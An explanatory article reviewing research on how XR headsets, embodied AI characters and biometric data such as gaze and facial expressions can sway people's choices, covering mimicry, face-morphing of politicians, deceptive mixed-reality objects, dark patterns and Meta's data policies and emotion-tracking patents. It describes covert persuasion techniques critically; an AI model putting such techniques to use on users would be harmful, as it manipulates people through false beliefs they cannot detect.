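Twenty people each had four short conversations with the counsellor, answering moderately personal questions. In two, the researchers instructed the model to be "verbally attuned", which meant acknowledging feelings, referring to details the person had given and offering light reassurance. In the other two, it stayed professional and neutral. The counsellor copied the user in one conversation of each kind.

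| Counsellor's words | Did it copy the user? | Average empathy rating | Average humanness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 42.0 | 7.0 |
| Neutral | Yes | 46.8 | 8.4 |
| Attuned | No | 50.9 | 7.6 |
| Attuned | Yes | 51.7 | 8.9 |

Attuned language raised the empathy rating by about seven points on average, a statistically significant difference. Copying raised it by less than three, which could have been due to chance. Copying had a larger effect on how human the counsellor seemed, but that effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). One participant said the attuned counsellor had reused their own words, which "made me feel seen".

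The wording effect is also uncertain. Gomez and colleagues did not match the length of the replies, so people may have responded partly to longer or more detailed answers. The counsellor interrupted some people who had paused to think, which made it seem less responsive regardless of its instructions.

The test of copying was even weaker, because the counsellor had nothing to copy if someone never smiled, tilted their head or slouched. The researchers therefore checked whether people who experienced more copying gave higher ratings. The link was not significant across all participants. It was fairly strong among the eight women, but the calculation used two conversations from each woman, which provide less evidence than one conversation from each of 16 women would. The link could also arise because people who like a counsellor probably smile at it more, which would give the software more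 to copy even if the copying had no effect on them.

Seeming empathetic might help a character persuade people, but Gomez and colleagues asked participants how they saw the counsellor and did not try to change their opinions or choices.

### Borrowing a face

A character can also look like the user. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, used morphing software to blend the faces of more than 1,000 US voters into photographs of politicians. They ran three experiments around different elections over three years. According to Pacific Standard's *It’s 10 P.M. Do You Know What Your Avatar Is Doing?*, one took place a week before the 2004 presidential election, when voters gave their opinions of George W. Bush and John Kerry after seeing photographs of both, one of them blended with the voter's own face. The blending significantly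 raised voters' support for the candidate who resembled them, and none of the voters recognised themselves.

The effect of facial similarity had limits. Bailenson and Iyengar's team also examined party, policy, gender and familiarity with the candidate, and concluded that voters rely "partly" on facial similarity. A commentator in Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* found the results interesting but thought they also showed how little a candidate's appearance can change an election.

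These voters looked at still photographs, and the software needed only a picture of each person taken beforehand. The technique is covert and personal, but it does not respond to the viewer in real time. An XR company could quite easily apply it to a moving character, because a headset that builds a likeness of its owner for video calls already has a detailed model of the owner's face.

In a shared virtual room, software can also show each person a different version of the same speaker. In *Transformed social interaction augmented gaze and social influence*, Bailenson, Beall and colleagues had a presenter read a persuasive passage to two listeners. An algorithm altered the presenter's head movements so that each listener saw the presenter looking only at them, which is impossible in a physical room. Women agreed with the message more in this condition than in the others. The researchers did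 not report the same effect for men.

Advertisers have borrowed identities more openly. Pacific Standard describes an experiment in which people liked a product more after seeing an advertisement that showed them using it. After Jeremy Bailenson gave a talk at LinkedIn, the company ran successful advertisements that showed members their own profile photos beside a job description. It later used photos of members' contacts who worked for or followed a company, but withdrew those advertisements after a public backlash. The voters in the morphing experiments never recognised the borrowed face, so they could not object to it.

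### Speaking characters and product choices

A character may also borrow the identity of a public figure. *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study from the MIT Media Lab, compared four speaking characters: a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. It randomly assigned 576 people in the United States to talk to one of these characters, type to a text chatbot, or have no conversation. Participants knew that the Thunberg and Watson characters were AI simulations that neither woman had endorsed.

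Before and after the conversation, participants chose between two products of equal price in each of four categories: snacks, shampoo, soap and fruit. One product in each pair had less packaging. The conversations lasted at least five minutes and dealt with packaging and sustainable shopping. All five AI systems could use the same facts.

| Group | Average change in low-packaging choices, out of four | Adjusted difference from the group with no conversation |
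|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +1.00 | +0.49 |
| Greta Thunberg | +1.07 | +0.61 |
| Emma Watson | +0.89 | +0.48 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.94 | +0.40 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | – |

People who talked to nobody made an average of 0.57 more low-packaging choices the second time, more than half of the raw change in every speaking group. They had answered questions about the environment between the two rounds and may have worked out what the task was about. The right-hand column adjusts for this shared shift and for differences in starting scores and personal characteristics. After these adjustments, the remaining increase for the speaking characters is roughly one extra low-packaging choice for every two people.

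Comparing the unnamed woman with the text chatbot is the best test of embodiment, because they had similar instructions and neither had a famous identity. Participants made 0.40 more low-packaging choices with the woman than with the chatbot (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). However, participants could hear the woman and answer her aloud as well as see her. The characters were static pictures, so they could not gesture or return a glance. The voice may therefore have mattered more than the visible body, or people may have absorbed the message better because they discussed it aloud.

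The four speaking characters did not differ significantly in their effect on choices, so a famous identity had no detectable added effect. The simulated Thunberg produced the largest shift in choices, but participants rated her barely more credible than the unnamed woman and rated the whale the most credible. An undisclosed imitation of someone the user knows personally might work differently, but this experiment did not include one.

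About two months later, 287 participants returned and repeated the task. Only the whale group still made significantly more low-packaging choices than the group with no conversation. Some participants had talked to their character again in the meantime, so this does not show that the effect of a single conversation lasted two months. In direct comparisons, the whale also did not do significantly better than the other three speaking characters.

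Nobody in this experiment bought or received anything, and the product pairs closely matched the subject of the conversation. A person might pick the refill pouch on a screen because the right answer has become obvious, but still buy the usual bottle in a shop. No group differed significantly from the one that had no conversation in how much of a study bonus people would pledge to a climate cause, or in how willing they were to share climate information.

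The experiment also ran on ordinary screens and used no biometric data. It supports the idea that a speaking character can influence people more than text does, but it is not evidence about a character that responds to the user's biometric data.

### Presence and a choice of snack

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive experiment in which, they say, giving the AI a virtual body increased people's sense of presence but did not reliably change whether they chose a healthy snack. Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024) report the experiment in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*. They had 60 people discuss health with a coach that ran on GPT-4. Forty met the coach as a virtual person in a living room, and the other 20 typed to it. The researchers then offered everyone a snack as thanks and recorded whether they took nuts or fruit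 snacks, which counted as healthy, or biscuits.

This was a better measure of behaviour than a choice on a screen, because people took real food and did not know that the choice was part of the experiment. But Lim and colleagues report snack results only for the VR group. They compare people whose coach shared their gender with people whose coach did not, and do not compare VR with text, so the results cannot show whether embodiment changed what people ate.

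The gender comparison is relevant to the face-blending results. Lim and colleagues expected people to prefer a coach of their own gender and follow its advice more, since people are often drawn to those who resemble them, but matching the coach's gender did not make it more likeable. People chose slightly healthier snacks after a coach of the opposite gender, though no pairing differed significantly from another. With fewer than 40 people in the analysis, the researchers could have missed a sizeable effect. Still, a designer cannot assume that making a character more like the user will always help.

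VR did clearly affect how the encounter felt. On five-point scales, people who met the virtual coach rated their sense of being in the same place as it at 3.5 on average, compared with 2.6 for those who typed. The two groups differed less in their sense of psychological connection, at 3.2 compared with 2.8. Because one group spoke in VR and the other typed on a screen, these differences too combine the effects of the body, the voice and the headset.

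The evidence is therefore strongest for a character's effect on how people experience a conversation. The evidence that speaking characters shift choices more than text comes from one large experiment with hypothetical products. The evidence on copying the user consists of a well-controlled early result on persuasion and later, inconsistent results that mostly concern rapport. None of these experiments gave a modern conversational agent live data about the user's movements and then measured a choice with real consequences. Lim and colleagues' set-up could do this if the coach copied some people's movements and replayed a stranger's movements to the rest before the snacks came out.

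## Virtual objects and scenes that change what people choose

An XR system can influence people through their surroundings as well as through a character. The spider experiment showed that a program can raise arousal by changing a scene, but this is useful to a shop or a political campaign only if the arousal affects what people choose afterwards.

### Excitement that carries over

Researchers at Leuphana University of Lüneburg, in Germany, tested this with a VR game and an imitation dating app (described in Yamashita, 2026, *男性は「VRゲーム」の興奮が異性のストライクゾーンを広げる*). They recruited 130 people on a university campus, with an average age of about 23, and randomly assigned each to spend three minutes in VR either looking at a quiet forest or playing the fast rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Everyone then saw eight invented dating profiles, all of the gender they were attracted to. They rated each person's looks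 and sexual warmth, their own compatibility and similarity with that person, whether the interest would be mutual and how likely a date was. Finally, they answered yes or no to each profile, as on a swiping app.

*Excitement from a virtual reality game spills over into men's romantic judgments* (Dolan, 2026) reports that men were more likely to find the profiles attractive after the game, but women were not.

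The experiment tests an older theory, the misattribution of arousal, which holds that people excited for one reason can mistake their racing heart or sweaty palms for attraction to whoever is in front of them. In the best-known demonstration, which Dutton and Aron published in 1974, men who had crossed a swaying suspension bridge were more likely to phone a female researcher afterwards than men who had crossed a solid one. But the men chose which bridge to cross, and those who chose the frightening one may also have been more willing to phone a stranger.

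Later researchers had trouble repeating the effect. Kenrick, Cialdini and Linder described four failed attempts in *Misattribution under Fear-Producing Circumstances* (1979). Foster, Witcher and colleagues pooled 33 experiments in *Arousal and Attraction* (1998) and found that arousal affected attraction on average, even when people could easily tell what had aroused them. This supports the carry-over but casts doubt on misattribution as the explanation, since people who know why their heart is racing are not mistaken about the cause.

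Random assignment avoids the problem with the bridges, but other explanations remain. *Beat Saber* is more fun than looking at a forest, so the men who played it may have been in a better mood. The forest may also have dampened the other men's interest. To tell whether the game raised the ratings or the forest lowered them, the researchers would have needed a third group that went straight to the profiles.

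The difference between men and women is harder to establish than the effect in men, and only a direct comparison of the two effects can show it. Suppose, with invented figures, that men said yes to an average of 3.0 profiles after the forest and 4.0 after the game, while women said yes to 3.0 and 3.6. With only about 65 people in each scene, the men's increase might be statistically significant and the women's might not, even though the two increases would be too similar to tell apart.

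Other findings suggest arousal does not make everybody more appealing. *Virtual reality study suggests physical effort decreases in the perceived pleasantness of human faces* (Dolan, 2022) describes a VR experiment in which moderate to vigorous effort made neutral faces seem less pleasant. *Beat Saber* also takes effort, so the exercise and the fun may have had opposite effects.

Meeting a flirtatious virtual character can make people in relationships less interested in others. In the three studies of *Biting the forbidden fruit*, participants talked to a virtual bartender who behaved either seductively or neutrally, and then interacted with a real person. Those who had met the seductive bartender later reported more desire for their partner and less for other people. The researchers had expected a similar result because they thought the bartender would be a mild threat that put people on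 their guard. An advertiser who used a flirtatious scene to make customers more open to temptation could get the opposite result.

Arousal may matter most where the evidence is ambiguous. Birnbaum (2026), in *Sexual arousal creates "tunnel vision" that makes ambiguous dating cues look like interest*, reports that sexually aroused people interpreted mixed signals optimistically and recognised a lack of interest only when the rejection was blunt. That work did not involve VR, and the arousal was already sexual, so it did not have to carry over from a non-sexual source. A dating profile is also more open to interpretation than two price tags, so a carry-over effect on dating judgements might not extend to grocery choices.

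Neither VR scene in the dating experiment changed in response to the player's arousal. An operator could also exploit the effect without biometric data, by showing an offer straight after the most exciting part of a game. A pulse reading might help the operator skip players who had been bored. A researcher could test this by showing some players the dating profiles when their own arousal peaked and others at a random point in the same game.

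### Mistaking virtual objects for real ones

A mixed-reality system can also affect a choice by changing what the options appear to be. People confuse virtual and real things even when nobody is trying to trick them. *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fifth of VR users sat down on a virtual chair without checking for a real one underneath. In another, researchers secretly replaced the live camera view in people's headsets with a computer reconstruction of the same room, and nobody spontaneously noticed.

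Wang and colleagues first asked 12 specialists in computer security and mixed reality to imagine how somebody might exploit this confusion. Some of the specialists' 36 scenarios added a virtual object, such as a "Closed" sign on an open shop. Others covered a real object to make it look like something else or appear to have different qualities, for example by making a clean shirt look stained.

The researchers then tested four of these deceptions on 26 people aged 20 to 38, who wore an Apple Vision Pro and believed they were evaluating helpful apps.

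| Task | What was misleading | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Building with blocks | Some blocks were virtual copies, and touching one started a ten-second advertisement | All 26 touched a copy, and 22 of them had taken at least one for a real block |
| Tidying a desk | A bin looked like a flower pot, a cup like a pen holder and a file tray like a fruit basket | 22 gave up on the job that needed the bin, 17 on the one that needed the cup and 7 on the one that needed the tray |
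| Choosing between goods | Identical products appeared to have different designs | 22 or 23, depending on the product, let the designs influence them |
| Walking between the tables | Virtual obstacles stood in the way | 23 walked around at least one, but only 3 had believed an obstacle was real |

The blocks give the clearest measure of how often people were fooled. Seven people mistook a copy for a real block once, ten did so twice and five did so three times, a total of 42 mistakes. If everybody encountered all three copies, they were fooled slightly more than half the time. Some people who discovered one fake were still fooled by the next.

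At the desk, some people noticed the virtual objects and still failed the task. Eleven said they could tell the flowers on the bin were virtual, but they concluded that the whole flower pot was virtual and never considered that a real object might be underneath. One participant still saw a fruit basket after confirming that the fruit was not real. The tray fooled the fewest people because most participants noticed the virtual fruit and worked out what it was covering.

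By contrast, 20 of the 23 walkers who made a detour knew that the obstacle was virtual. Several had good reasons to avoid it anyway. One thought that it "might be hiding something real underneath", and stepping aside takes little effort. The app changed where these people went even though they knew the object was virtual, so visibly marking virtual objects may not prevent this kind of influence, at least where avoiding the object is easier than checking it.

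The shopping task comes closest to advertising. For T-shirts, notebooks and canvas bags, participants chose between two physically identical items at different prices. The headset displayed an attractive design on the more expensive item and an off-putting design on the cheaper one. For example, the more expensive T-shirt had a Nike logo, and the cheaper one had a logo reading "Abibas". Many participants knew the designs were virtual but still used them to decide.

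Wang and colleagues count 85 to 88 per cent of the choices as influenced by the designs. This includes everyone whose choice or stated reasons depended on the design, even if they didn't pick the more expensive product. For the T-shirts, the logos influenced 22 of the 26 participants. Of those 22, 19 favoured Nike, so the logos helped sell the more expensive shirt to 73 per cent of all participants.

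The researchers compare such figures with an even split, the result they would expect for identical products. But the prices differed, so most people would probably have chosen the cheaper shirt if both had been plain, and the effect may be larger than the comparison suggests. A group that saw the plain shirts would have shown whether it was, but not whether shoppers were drawn to one logo or put off by the other, because the headset always changed both products.

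A shopper who uses a design they know to be virtual is not necessarily making a mistake, because they might reasonably think the app is previewing how the printed shirt will look. But people may also trust whatever a device displays too much. In an experiment in *Mind Games! Exploring the Impact of Dark Patterns in Mixed Reality Scenarios* (Meinhardt, Demharter and colleagues, 2025), participants tended to trust information on an AR device over what the person in front of them said.

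Participants rated the shopping and walking apps as more plausible, less tiring and easier to use than the other two. For plausibility, they gave the first two about 5.5 on a seven-point scale and the others about 4.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the most effective deceptions also felt the best. The evidence for a link is thin because the success rates hardly differed. They were 85 to 88 per cent for the products, 88 per cent for the obstacles, and 85 per cent for both the bin and the blocks. The ratings show that people can find an app pleasant and believable while it is misleading them, so a company could not rely on complaints or poor reviews to reveal the deception.

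When the advertisements appeared, nobody's first thought was of an attacker. People's first explanations included a software bug, part of the experiment and a free app funded by advertising. Nineteen of the 26 eventually worked out that touching virtual blocks was the cause. The cover story probably made people less suspicious, since people who have agreed to test an unfinished app expect bugs.

Wang and colleagues prepared the virtual objects in advance and lined up the copied blocks by hand. The block-building app tracked people's hands to detect when they touched a copy, but none of the four apps chose what to show based on a person's gaze, pulse or expression. The experiment therefore tested the effect of a convincing fixed scene. It did not test whether software could automatically produce equally convincing objects in an unfamiliar street.

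### A paid object that only one person sees

Rosenberg calls the commercial version of this technique virtual product placement. A sponsor pays to insert a promotional object or experience into a person's surroundings, where it looks like a natural part of the scene. When an actor in a film holds a branded drink, every viewer sees the same drink and knows that someone arranged the scene. An augmented reality system, by contrast, can add products to a real street and vary them for each passer-by.

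In Rosenberg's example, a man profiled as a sports fan is walking through a city. He sees someone coming towards him in his favourite team's jersey, with an advertisement on it for a sports bar a few blocks ahead. Other people on the pavement may see something else.

To do this, the system needs to know which team the man supports, where he is and which way he is walking. It might have learned his team from his purchases, and would need location data for the rest. It could then draw the jersey over a real pedestrian's coat, or generate the pedestrian too. The man would know about the bar, but not that a sponsor had placed the jersey there to draw his attention to it. If he goes in because he thinks other fans are heading there, the placement has influenced him through a false belief, which is manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. A friend beside him who saw an ordinary coat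 could expose the trick, but people seldom discuss what strangers are wearing.

It is harder to tell whether the jersey has changed what he does. Suppose the system identifies 15,000 fans near the bar and randomly splits them into three equal groups.

| What the fans saw (invented figures) | Fans in the group | Visited the bar |
|---|---|---|
| No virtual jersey | 5,000 | 250 |
| Jersey at a random moment | 5,000 | 300 |
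| Jersey at a moment chosen from their gaze and pulse | 5,000 | 310 |

Of the 300 fans who came to the bar after seeing a randomly timed jersey, 250 would have come anyway. The jersey therefore brought in 50 extra customers, or one for every hundred fans who saw it. Ten more came when biometric data determined the timing, a difference that could easily be chance. In this example the placement works, and almost all of its effect comes from the profile and the false scene. With other figures the biometric readings might matter a great deal, and only an experiment with all three groups could show whether they do.

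A system can also remove things from view. Meinhardt and colleagues describe techniques known as diminished reality, which researchers have used to hide people, vehicles and buildings. They suggest that a company could hide competing brands on a shop's shelves. Shoppers might find this harder to notice than an extra jersey, because nothing has been added for them to see. It would also change the choice more fundamentally, because shoppers can't consider a product they can't see.

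### Reactions to manipulation that people can see

Meinhardt and colleagues studied how people feel about less subtle techniques. They adapted four kinds of "dark pattern", a design that gets people to do something they did not intend, such as signing up for a subscription. They filmed a walk through the centre of Augsburg, Germany, and added graphics to show what someone wearing mixed-reality glasses might see. Of the 13 two-minute videos they made, one contained only directions, a weather forecast and information about the surroundings. Each of the others added one of the four patterns to a restaurant, a passer-by's shoes or a woman in the street.

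| Pattern | An example from the videos |
|---|---|
| Emotional or sensory manipulation | Hearts surround the woman, with the words "She likes you" |
| Forced registration | A heart and a lock cover the woman's face until the wearer pays for the "pro version" |
| Hiding information | The glasses put the shoes in a shopping basket without asking |
| Urgency | A countdown runs beside the shoes, which are half price |

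Seventy-four people in the United States watched all 13 videos on ordinary monitors. They rated their comfort with the plain version at 3.59 out of 5 and were less comfortable with each of the 12 manipulative versions. Each manipulative version also increased reactance, the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. Willingness to use such glasses, on a seven-point scale, was 4.67 for the plain version and averaged 3.64 for emotional manipulation and 3.14 for forced registration.

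Participants objected most strongly to the locked face and the shoes in the basket. One wrote that seeing products or faces blocked out "actively disgusted me". They objected comparatively little to the message that the woman liked the viewer, although she had said nothing of the kind. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that people found the message flattering, and warn that flattery may be the more dangerous technique because people resist it less.

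It is unclear how much of the discomfort came from manipulation, because every manipulative version also showed more graphics, and some viewers complained that these blocked their view of real hazards. A video with an honest advertisement of the same size would have helped separate dislike of being manipulated from dislike of clutter or advertising. The researchers also tested only one design for each combination, so a less crude countdown might have bothered people less.

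A more important limit is that the participants could see what the glasses were doing. They recognised the manipulative versions as manipulative and had nothing to buy or book, so the experiment measured their opinions of the patterns, not whether the patterns changed their choices. If the video had shown Rosenberg's jersey on a passer-by without comment, viewers might have rated it as comfortably as the plain version, because they would not have noticed a technique to resent. High reactance to a locked face therefore does not show that people would resist a subtler placement.

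Noticing a pattern may not be enough to resist it either. Meinhardt and colleagues give the example of people who keep scrolling even though they know that endless scrolling keeps them on social media. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study walked around obstacles that they knew were virtual. Resentment might still affect a slower decision, such as whether to buy the glasses.

### From a choice in a headset to a purchase

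Opinions and hypothetical choices are weak evidence about purchases because people don't spend any money when they give them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their shopping task and recommend experiments in which participants have a stake in their choices. A researcher could give each shopper 20 dollars, let them make several choices and then draw one at random, which they would have to pay for and take home. Since any choice could be the one drawn, shoppers would have a reason to choose as they would in a shop.

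If this method were used with the T-shirts, the logo would disappear when the buyer took off the headset. Buyers who expected to take home a Nike shirt would have been cheated, while those who understood that the shirts were identical would presumably buy the cheaper one. If people who had been told the shirts were identical still bought the more expensive one because of its virtual logo, that would be good evidence that appearance can override what a buyer knows.

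Some experiments have measured real choices rather than imagined purchases. In an AR study with 15 participants, cited by both Wang and colleagues and Meinhardt and colleagues, more people agreed to share their personal data when the researchers placed a virtual menu behind an object such as a street light. Agreeing to share data is closer to a real commercial decision than rating a video, though a sample of 15 can give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. Lim and colleagues also tested a real choice when they offered participants a snack after the health coaching.

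These studies did not establish what biometric adaptation adds. The dating experiment used two fixed scenes, the misleading apps showed everyone the same objects, and the Augsburg videos could not respond to their viewers. An operator could try to produce any effect the studies found without reading anyone's emotions.

Marketers can also use biometric data without a closed loop. Bettiga, Mandolfo and colleagues, in *How virtual reality shapes visitor experiences during the pre-visit stage*, study VR previews of tourist destinations and place their work in neuromarketing, which uses body and brain measurements to learn how customers react. A travel company could record the pulses of 50 volunteers as they watched three versions of a beach, then show every customer the version that had excited the volunteers most. The company would have used biometric data to choose the scene, but the customers'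 own headsets would not need to measure anything.

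## What Meta and other headset makers collect and allow

A company can test three VR beaches on 50 volunteers without any biometric data from its customers. To react to a customer's own eyes or face, it would need readings from that customer's headset, and the headset's maker decides which readings leave the device. Meta has separate privacy notices for eye tracking and facial expressions, both in force since September 2025, and both cover only the Quest Pro.

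### The path of a glance

Cameras inside Meta's Quest Pro headset photograph the wearer's eyes to track their gaze. According to Meta's *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), software on the headset uses the pictures to estimate where the wearer is looking and then deletes them, and Meta does not collect the pictures or store them on its servers.

The estimate, which Meta calls "abstracted gaze data", can leave the headset. The headset keeps overwriting it with newer readings, but Meta may also process it on its own servers, for instance to make her avatar look at the right person. If the headset crashes, it sends Meta a log that may contain her most recent gaze data.

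| Data | What happens to it | Do apps receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the eyes | The headset processes and deletes them | No |
| Estimated gaze | The headset overwrites it, Meta's servers may process it, and crash logs may include it | Yes, if the user agrees |
| Calibration (corrections for each eye) | The headset keeps it until the user deletes it or the account, and crash logs may include it | No |
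| Tracking quality and time taken to find the eyes | Meta collects and keeps it | Not stated |

Meta sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps the data that reaches its servers. It promises to separate the data from the user's account once the company no longer needs it to provide the service or improve eye tracking. This protects users less than deletion would, because researchers have re-identified people from their eye movements alone.

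Users can also choose to share "additional data" about how they use the headset, "including eye tracking", so that Meta can personalise their experience and improve its products. The wording of the notice could mean that Meta learns only that the woman used eye tracking for an hour, or that it also learns what she looked at. Meta is more specific about its glasses and wristbands, and excludes photos and videos from the additional data that their owners can agree to share.

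Meta's *Natural Facial Expressions Privacy Notice* (2025) describes almost the same process for the face. The headset deletes the pictures and keeps a set of generic expressions, such as a broad smile or a frown. In its instructions for developers, Meta explains that an app receives a number for the strength of each expression, such as how far an eyebrow is raised. One smile can raise several of these numbers, because the cheeks and eyes move with the mouth.

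Deleting the pictures stops anyone from looking at the user's face, but it does little to prevent emotion inference, because an app can guess a user's mood without a photograph. The virtual counsellor built by Gomez and colleagues detected smiles and lowered brows from scores that a Quest Pro supplied. Jarin and colleagues used facial data from the same headset model to predict which people described themselves as stressed.

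### What apps can do with the data

An app must ask before it receives gaze or facial data, and its page in Meta's store shows whether it supports them. If the user agrees, the app receives the data in real time while she is in the app. If it is another company's app, that company's privacy policy applies. Meta's developer policy limits what developers may do with the data, but Meta warns users that it does not control how such an app uses, stores or shares the data. It advises users to give access only to apps they trust.

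That advice is hard to follow because one permission can cover several uses. If a player lets a game track her gaze so that she can aim by looking, the developer can also use that data to detect which items in the game's shop she keeps looking at. She would see no new permission request if the developer started doing this.

A headset maker can avoid this problem by withholding gaze data from apps. When Apple announced the Vision Pro in 2023, it said that apps would learn what a wearer selected but not where the wearer had looked beforehand. An app on such a headset could still study what people select, as websites do, but it could not detect what they considered but did not select.

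Avatars can also expose facial expressions in a way that permissions do not cover. When an avatar copies its owner's face, the expression is visible to everyone in the virtual room and to any software another visitor is running. Meta (2025) warns in its privacy policy for headsets and glasses that other people in a public virtual space can record a user's avatar.

Many users still want expressive avatars. In VRChat, a social VR platform, people relied for years on add-ons and a community-made app to give their avatars full facial movement. Luna (2026), in *VRChat Gets Native Face Tracking Support In Open Beta*, reports that the company built the feature into a test version in October 2026. Face tracking restores much of the ordinary conversation that people lose when they cannot convey a smile in a virtual room.

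Parents can open Meta accounts for children aged 10 to 12, but cannot switch on eye tracking or facial expressions for them.

### Whether Meta may use gaze and faces for advertising

Neither of the two notices mentions advertising. The broader privacy policy does, and it supports two readings.

On one reading, Meta's statements about data collection seem to allow it to choose or assess advertisements with gaze data. Meta lists gaze and facial expressions under the information it collects about a user's "physical characteristics and movements". It also says that it uses the information it collects from VR products for purposes that include measurement, analytics, and "ads and commercial content".

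The second reading would rule it out, or at least not authorise it. Meta says it uses gaze data to sharpen pictures, let users interact with virtual objects, and make avatars lifelike. Its description of advertising inside VR mentions the user's profile and "activity", such as purchases, downloads and time spent in apps, but not gaze. Meta could argue that these specific passages limit the general one.

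But Meta never says that it uses gaze data *only* for the three purposes, whereas it does say in the same policy that it keeps crash logs only to diagnose and fix problems. The terms therefore don't clearly permit advertising based on gaze or facial expression, but they don't exclude it either.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, discussed advertising in virtual worlds in an interview quoted in TechRadar's *Facebook Meta patents would fill the metaverse with ads*. He said Meta would not sell eye-tracking data to advertisers, but would need data to know "whether people engage with an advertisement or not".

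Counting how many people looked at a virtual billboard is much less intrusive than working out how to unsettle them. But the count also provides the measurements a closed loop needs, and the same data would let the system keep whichever version of the billboard held a person's gaze longest.

Under the policy, Meta also processes voice recordings and transcripts when people talk to its assistant in VR or to game characters that run on generative AI. Its glasses store voice interactions with the assistant by default, and Meta uses these interactions to improve its products. A voice can reveal mood, and the most ambitious emotion-reading system that Meta has described would start from the user's voice.

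### Patents on adapting to faces and moods

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but the owner does not have to build it. Large companies patent many ideas they never use. A patent is therefore evidence that someone at the company worked out a method and thought it worth protecting.

In January 2022 the *Financial Times* reviewed a group of Meta's virtual reality patents and patent applications. Silicon UK's *Meta Patent Filings Reveal Metaverse Business Model Plans* describes one, granted on 4 January, for a headset that tracks facial expressions and would "adapt media content" in response. Biometric Update's *Meta patents suggest biometric data capture for personalized advertising* reports that others described using pupil movements, body poses and crumpled noses to animate avatars. It adds that the *Financial Times* concluded Meta also meant to use such data to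 target advertisements and sponsored content. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's patents "don't necessarily cover the technology used in our products and services".

A film that adapts to the viewer's face might, for example, pause when the viewer looks confused, and an advertisement might change its music until the viewer smiles.

The second filing, made public on 2 July 2026, is an application that the patent office may still refuse, although several news outlets called it a patent. In the system The Hacker News (2026) describes, a device such as smart glasses, a phone or a home speaker records the user's speech, either all day or at set times. Software transcribes the speech, and an AI model estimates emotion from the words, tone, pace, laughs and sighs. The system attaches the time, the place and the user's activity to each estimate, and builds a summary over a day or a month.

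One example in the application tells the user, "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends."

Besides the voice, the system could use pupil size, blink rate and eye moisture, which Meta's inventor mentions as signs of stress or crying. The emotional profile could also include the posts a person views or likes and how quickly they switch between apps. eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026) adds the times when users take their medication to this list.

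A workout coach then acts on the estimates. It watches the user's form through smart glasses, eases off when the user sounds tired or discouraged, and may "admonish" one who seems to be slacking. This closed loop would use emotion inference to change what a person does. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it need not be manipulative, because the user would have asked for coaching and could read the emotional summaries. The system would also show the words behind each estimate, so a user could see if it had mistaken a joke for anger.

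The core of the application, however, is emotional analysis rather than coaching. A patent's legal force comes from its numbered claims, which are either independent or add details to another claim. The application has 20 claims, and the three independent ones cover only emotional analysis. Coaching appears only in dependent claims. If the patent office granted the claims in that form, Meta could assert rights over the emotional log whatever the log was for.

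404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* contrasts the stated aim of better workouts with the billions that Meta earns from targeted advertising. Meta's business is a fair reason for suspicion, but these outlets quote nothing from the application about selling. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company may not develop the product even if it gets the patent.

The Daily Upside's *Tech Firms Read the Look on Your Face* reports that Meta and Sony have both applied for patents on tracking facial expressions in a headset. Meta's application describes a version that shines light on the face and uses a light detector instead of a camera. If it worked, it could make face tracking possible on devices too small for a set of inward-facing cameras.

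### Emotion reading in products on sale

Amazon has already sold emotion inference to consumers. In 2020 it launched Tone, a feature of its Halo wearable that analyzed the pitch and pace of the wearer's voice and reported whether they sounded, for example, calm or frustrated. According to The Hacker News, Tone processed the voice samples on the wearer's phone and then deleted them. Senator Amy Klobuchar nevertheless complained to health regulators that Halo's collection of voice and body data was unusually intrusive. Amazon closed the Halo line in 2023 but did not cite privacy as the reason.

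*Rekindle*, a 2026 game for Samsung's Galaxy XR headset, responds to the player's mood, whereas Tone only described a mood to the person who had it. Vargas (2026), in *This VR empathy game could be the start of something much creepier*, describes *Rekindle* as an empathy game that uses face tracking to turn the player's emotions into gameplay. A commercial headset and game can therefore already track a face and adapt a scene to it.

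The empathy game *Rekindle* uses the player's expression as an input, and its appeal depends on the player knowing that. A player who knows that a smile will move the story along can smile on purpose. The man in Rosenberg's coffeehouse lacks that control because he doesn't know that a system is tracking his smile. Expressing an emotion on purpose may still change how a player feels, and the game's makers presumably hope it will.

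Vargas expects the same idea to spread to therapy, safety systems and everyday interfaces. People in those settings may have less reason to think about their faces than someone who chose to play an emotion-reading game, because they have come for something else, such as shopping or getting help.

### The dispute over Meta's glasses

Public argument about Meta in late 2026 has centred on a different danger, smart glasses recording people. When a wearer asks Meta's assistant about something in view, the glasses take a picture for the assistant to analyse. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* explains that Meta stored these pictures and that outside contractors reviewed and labelled them to train its AI.

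Bell (2026) reported in *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* that Meta let owners of its glasses opt out in September 2026. Turning off the setting "Store visual data from AI experiences" stops Meta from storing new pictures of this kind, showing them to human reviewers or training on them, according to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026). Ordinary photos and videos were never part of that process and stay on the glasses until the owner imports them to a phone.

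The setting does not affect pictures that Meta has already processed, anything the owner says to the assistant, or metadata, including the descriptions that the AI writes of each picture. If a man asks his glasses about a packet of sleeping pills, Meta would discard the picture but might keep a written record that he was looking at sleeping pills, which would be more convenient for an advertiser than the picture.

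A month later, on 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry. Yildirim (2026), in *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*, reports that they asked Meta how it had assessed the privacy risks before launch, whether it had examined the effects on human rights, and what safeguards it now has. They objected to training AI on the glasses' pictures. Earlier in the year, two Swedish news outlets had revealed that contractors in Kenya were viewing sexual material the glasses had captured. Meta ended that contract, but some owners have sued, saying they often did not know the glasses were recording.

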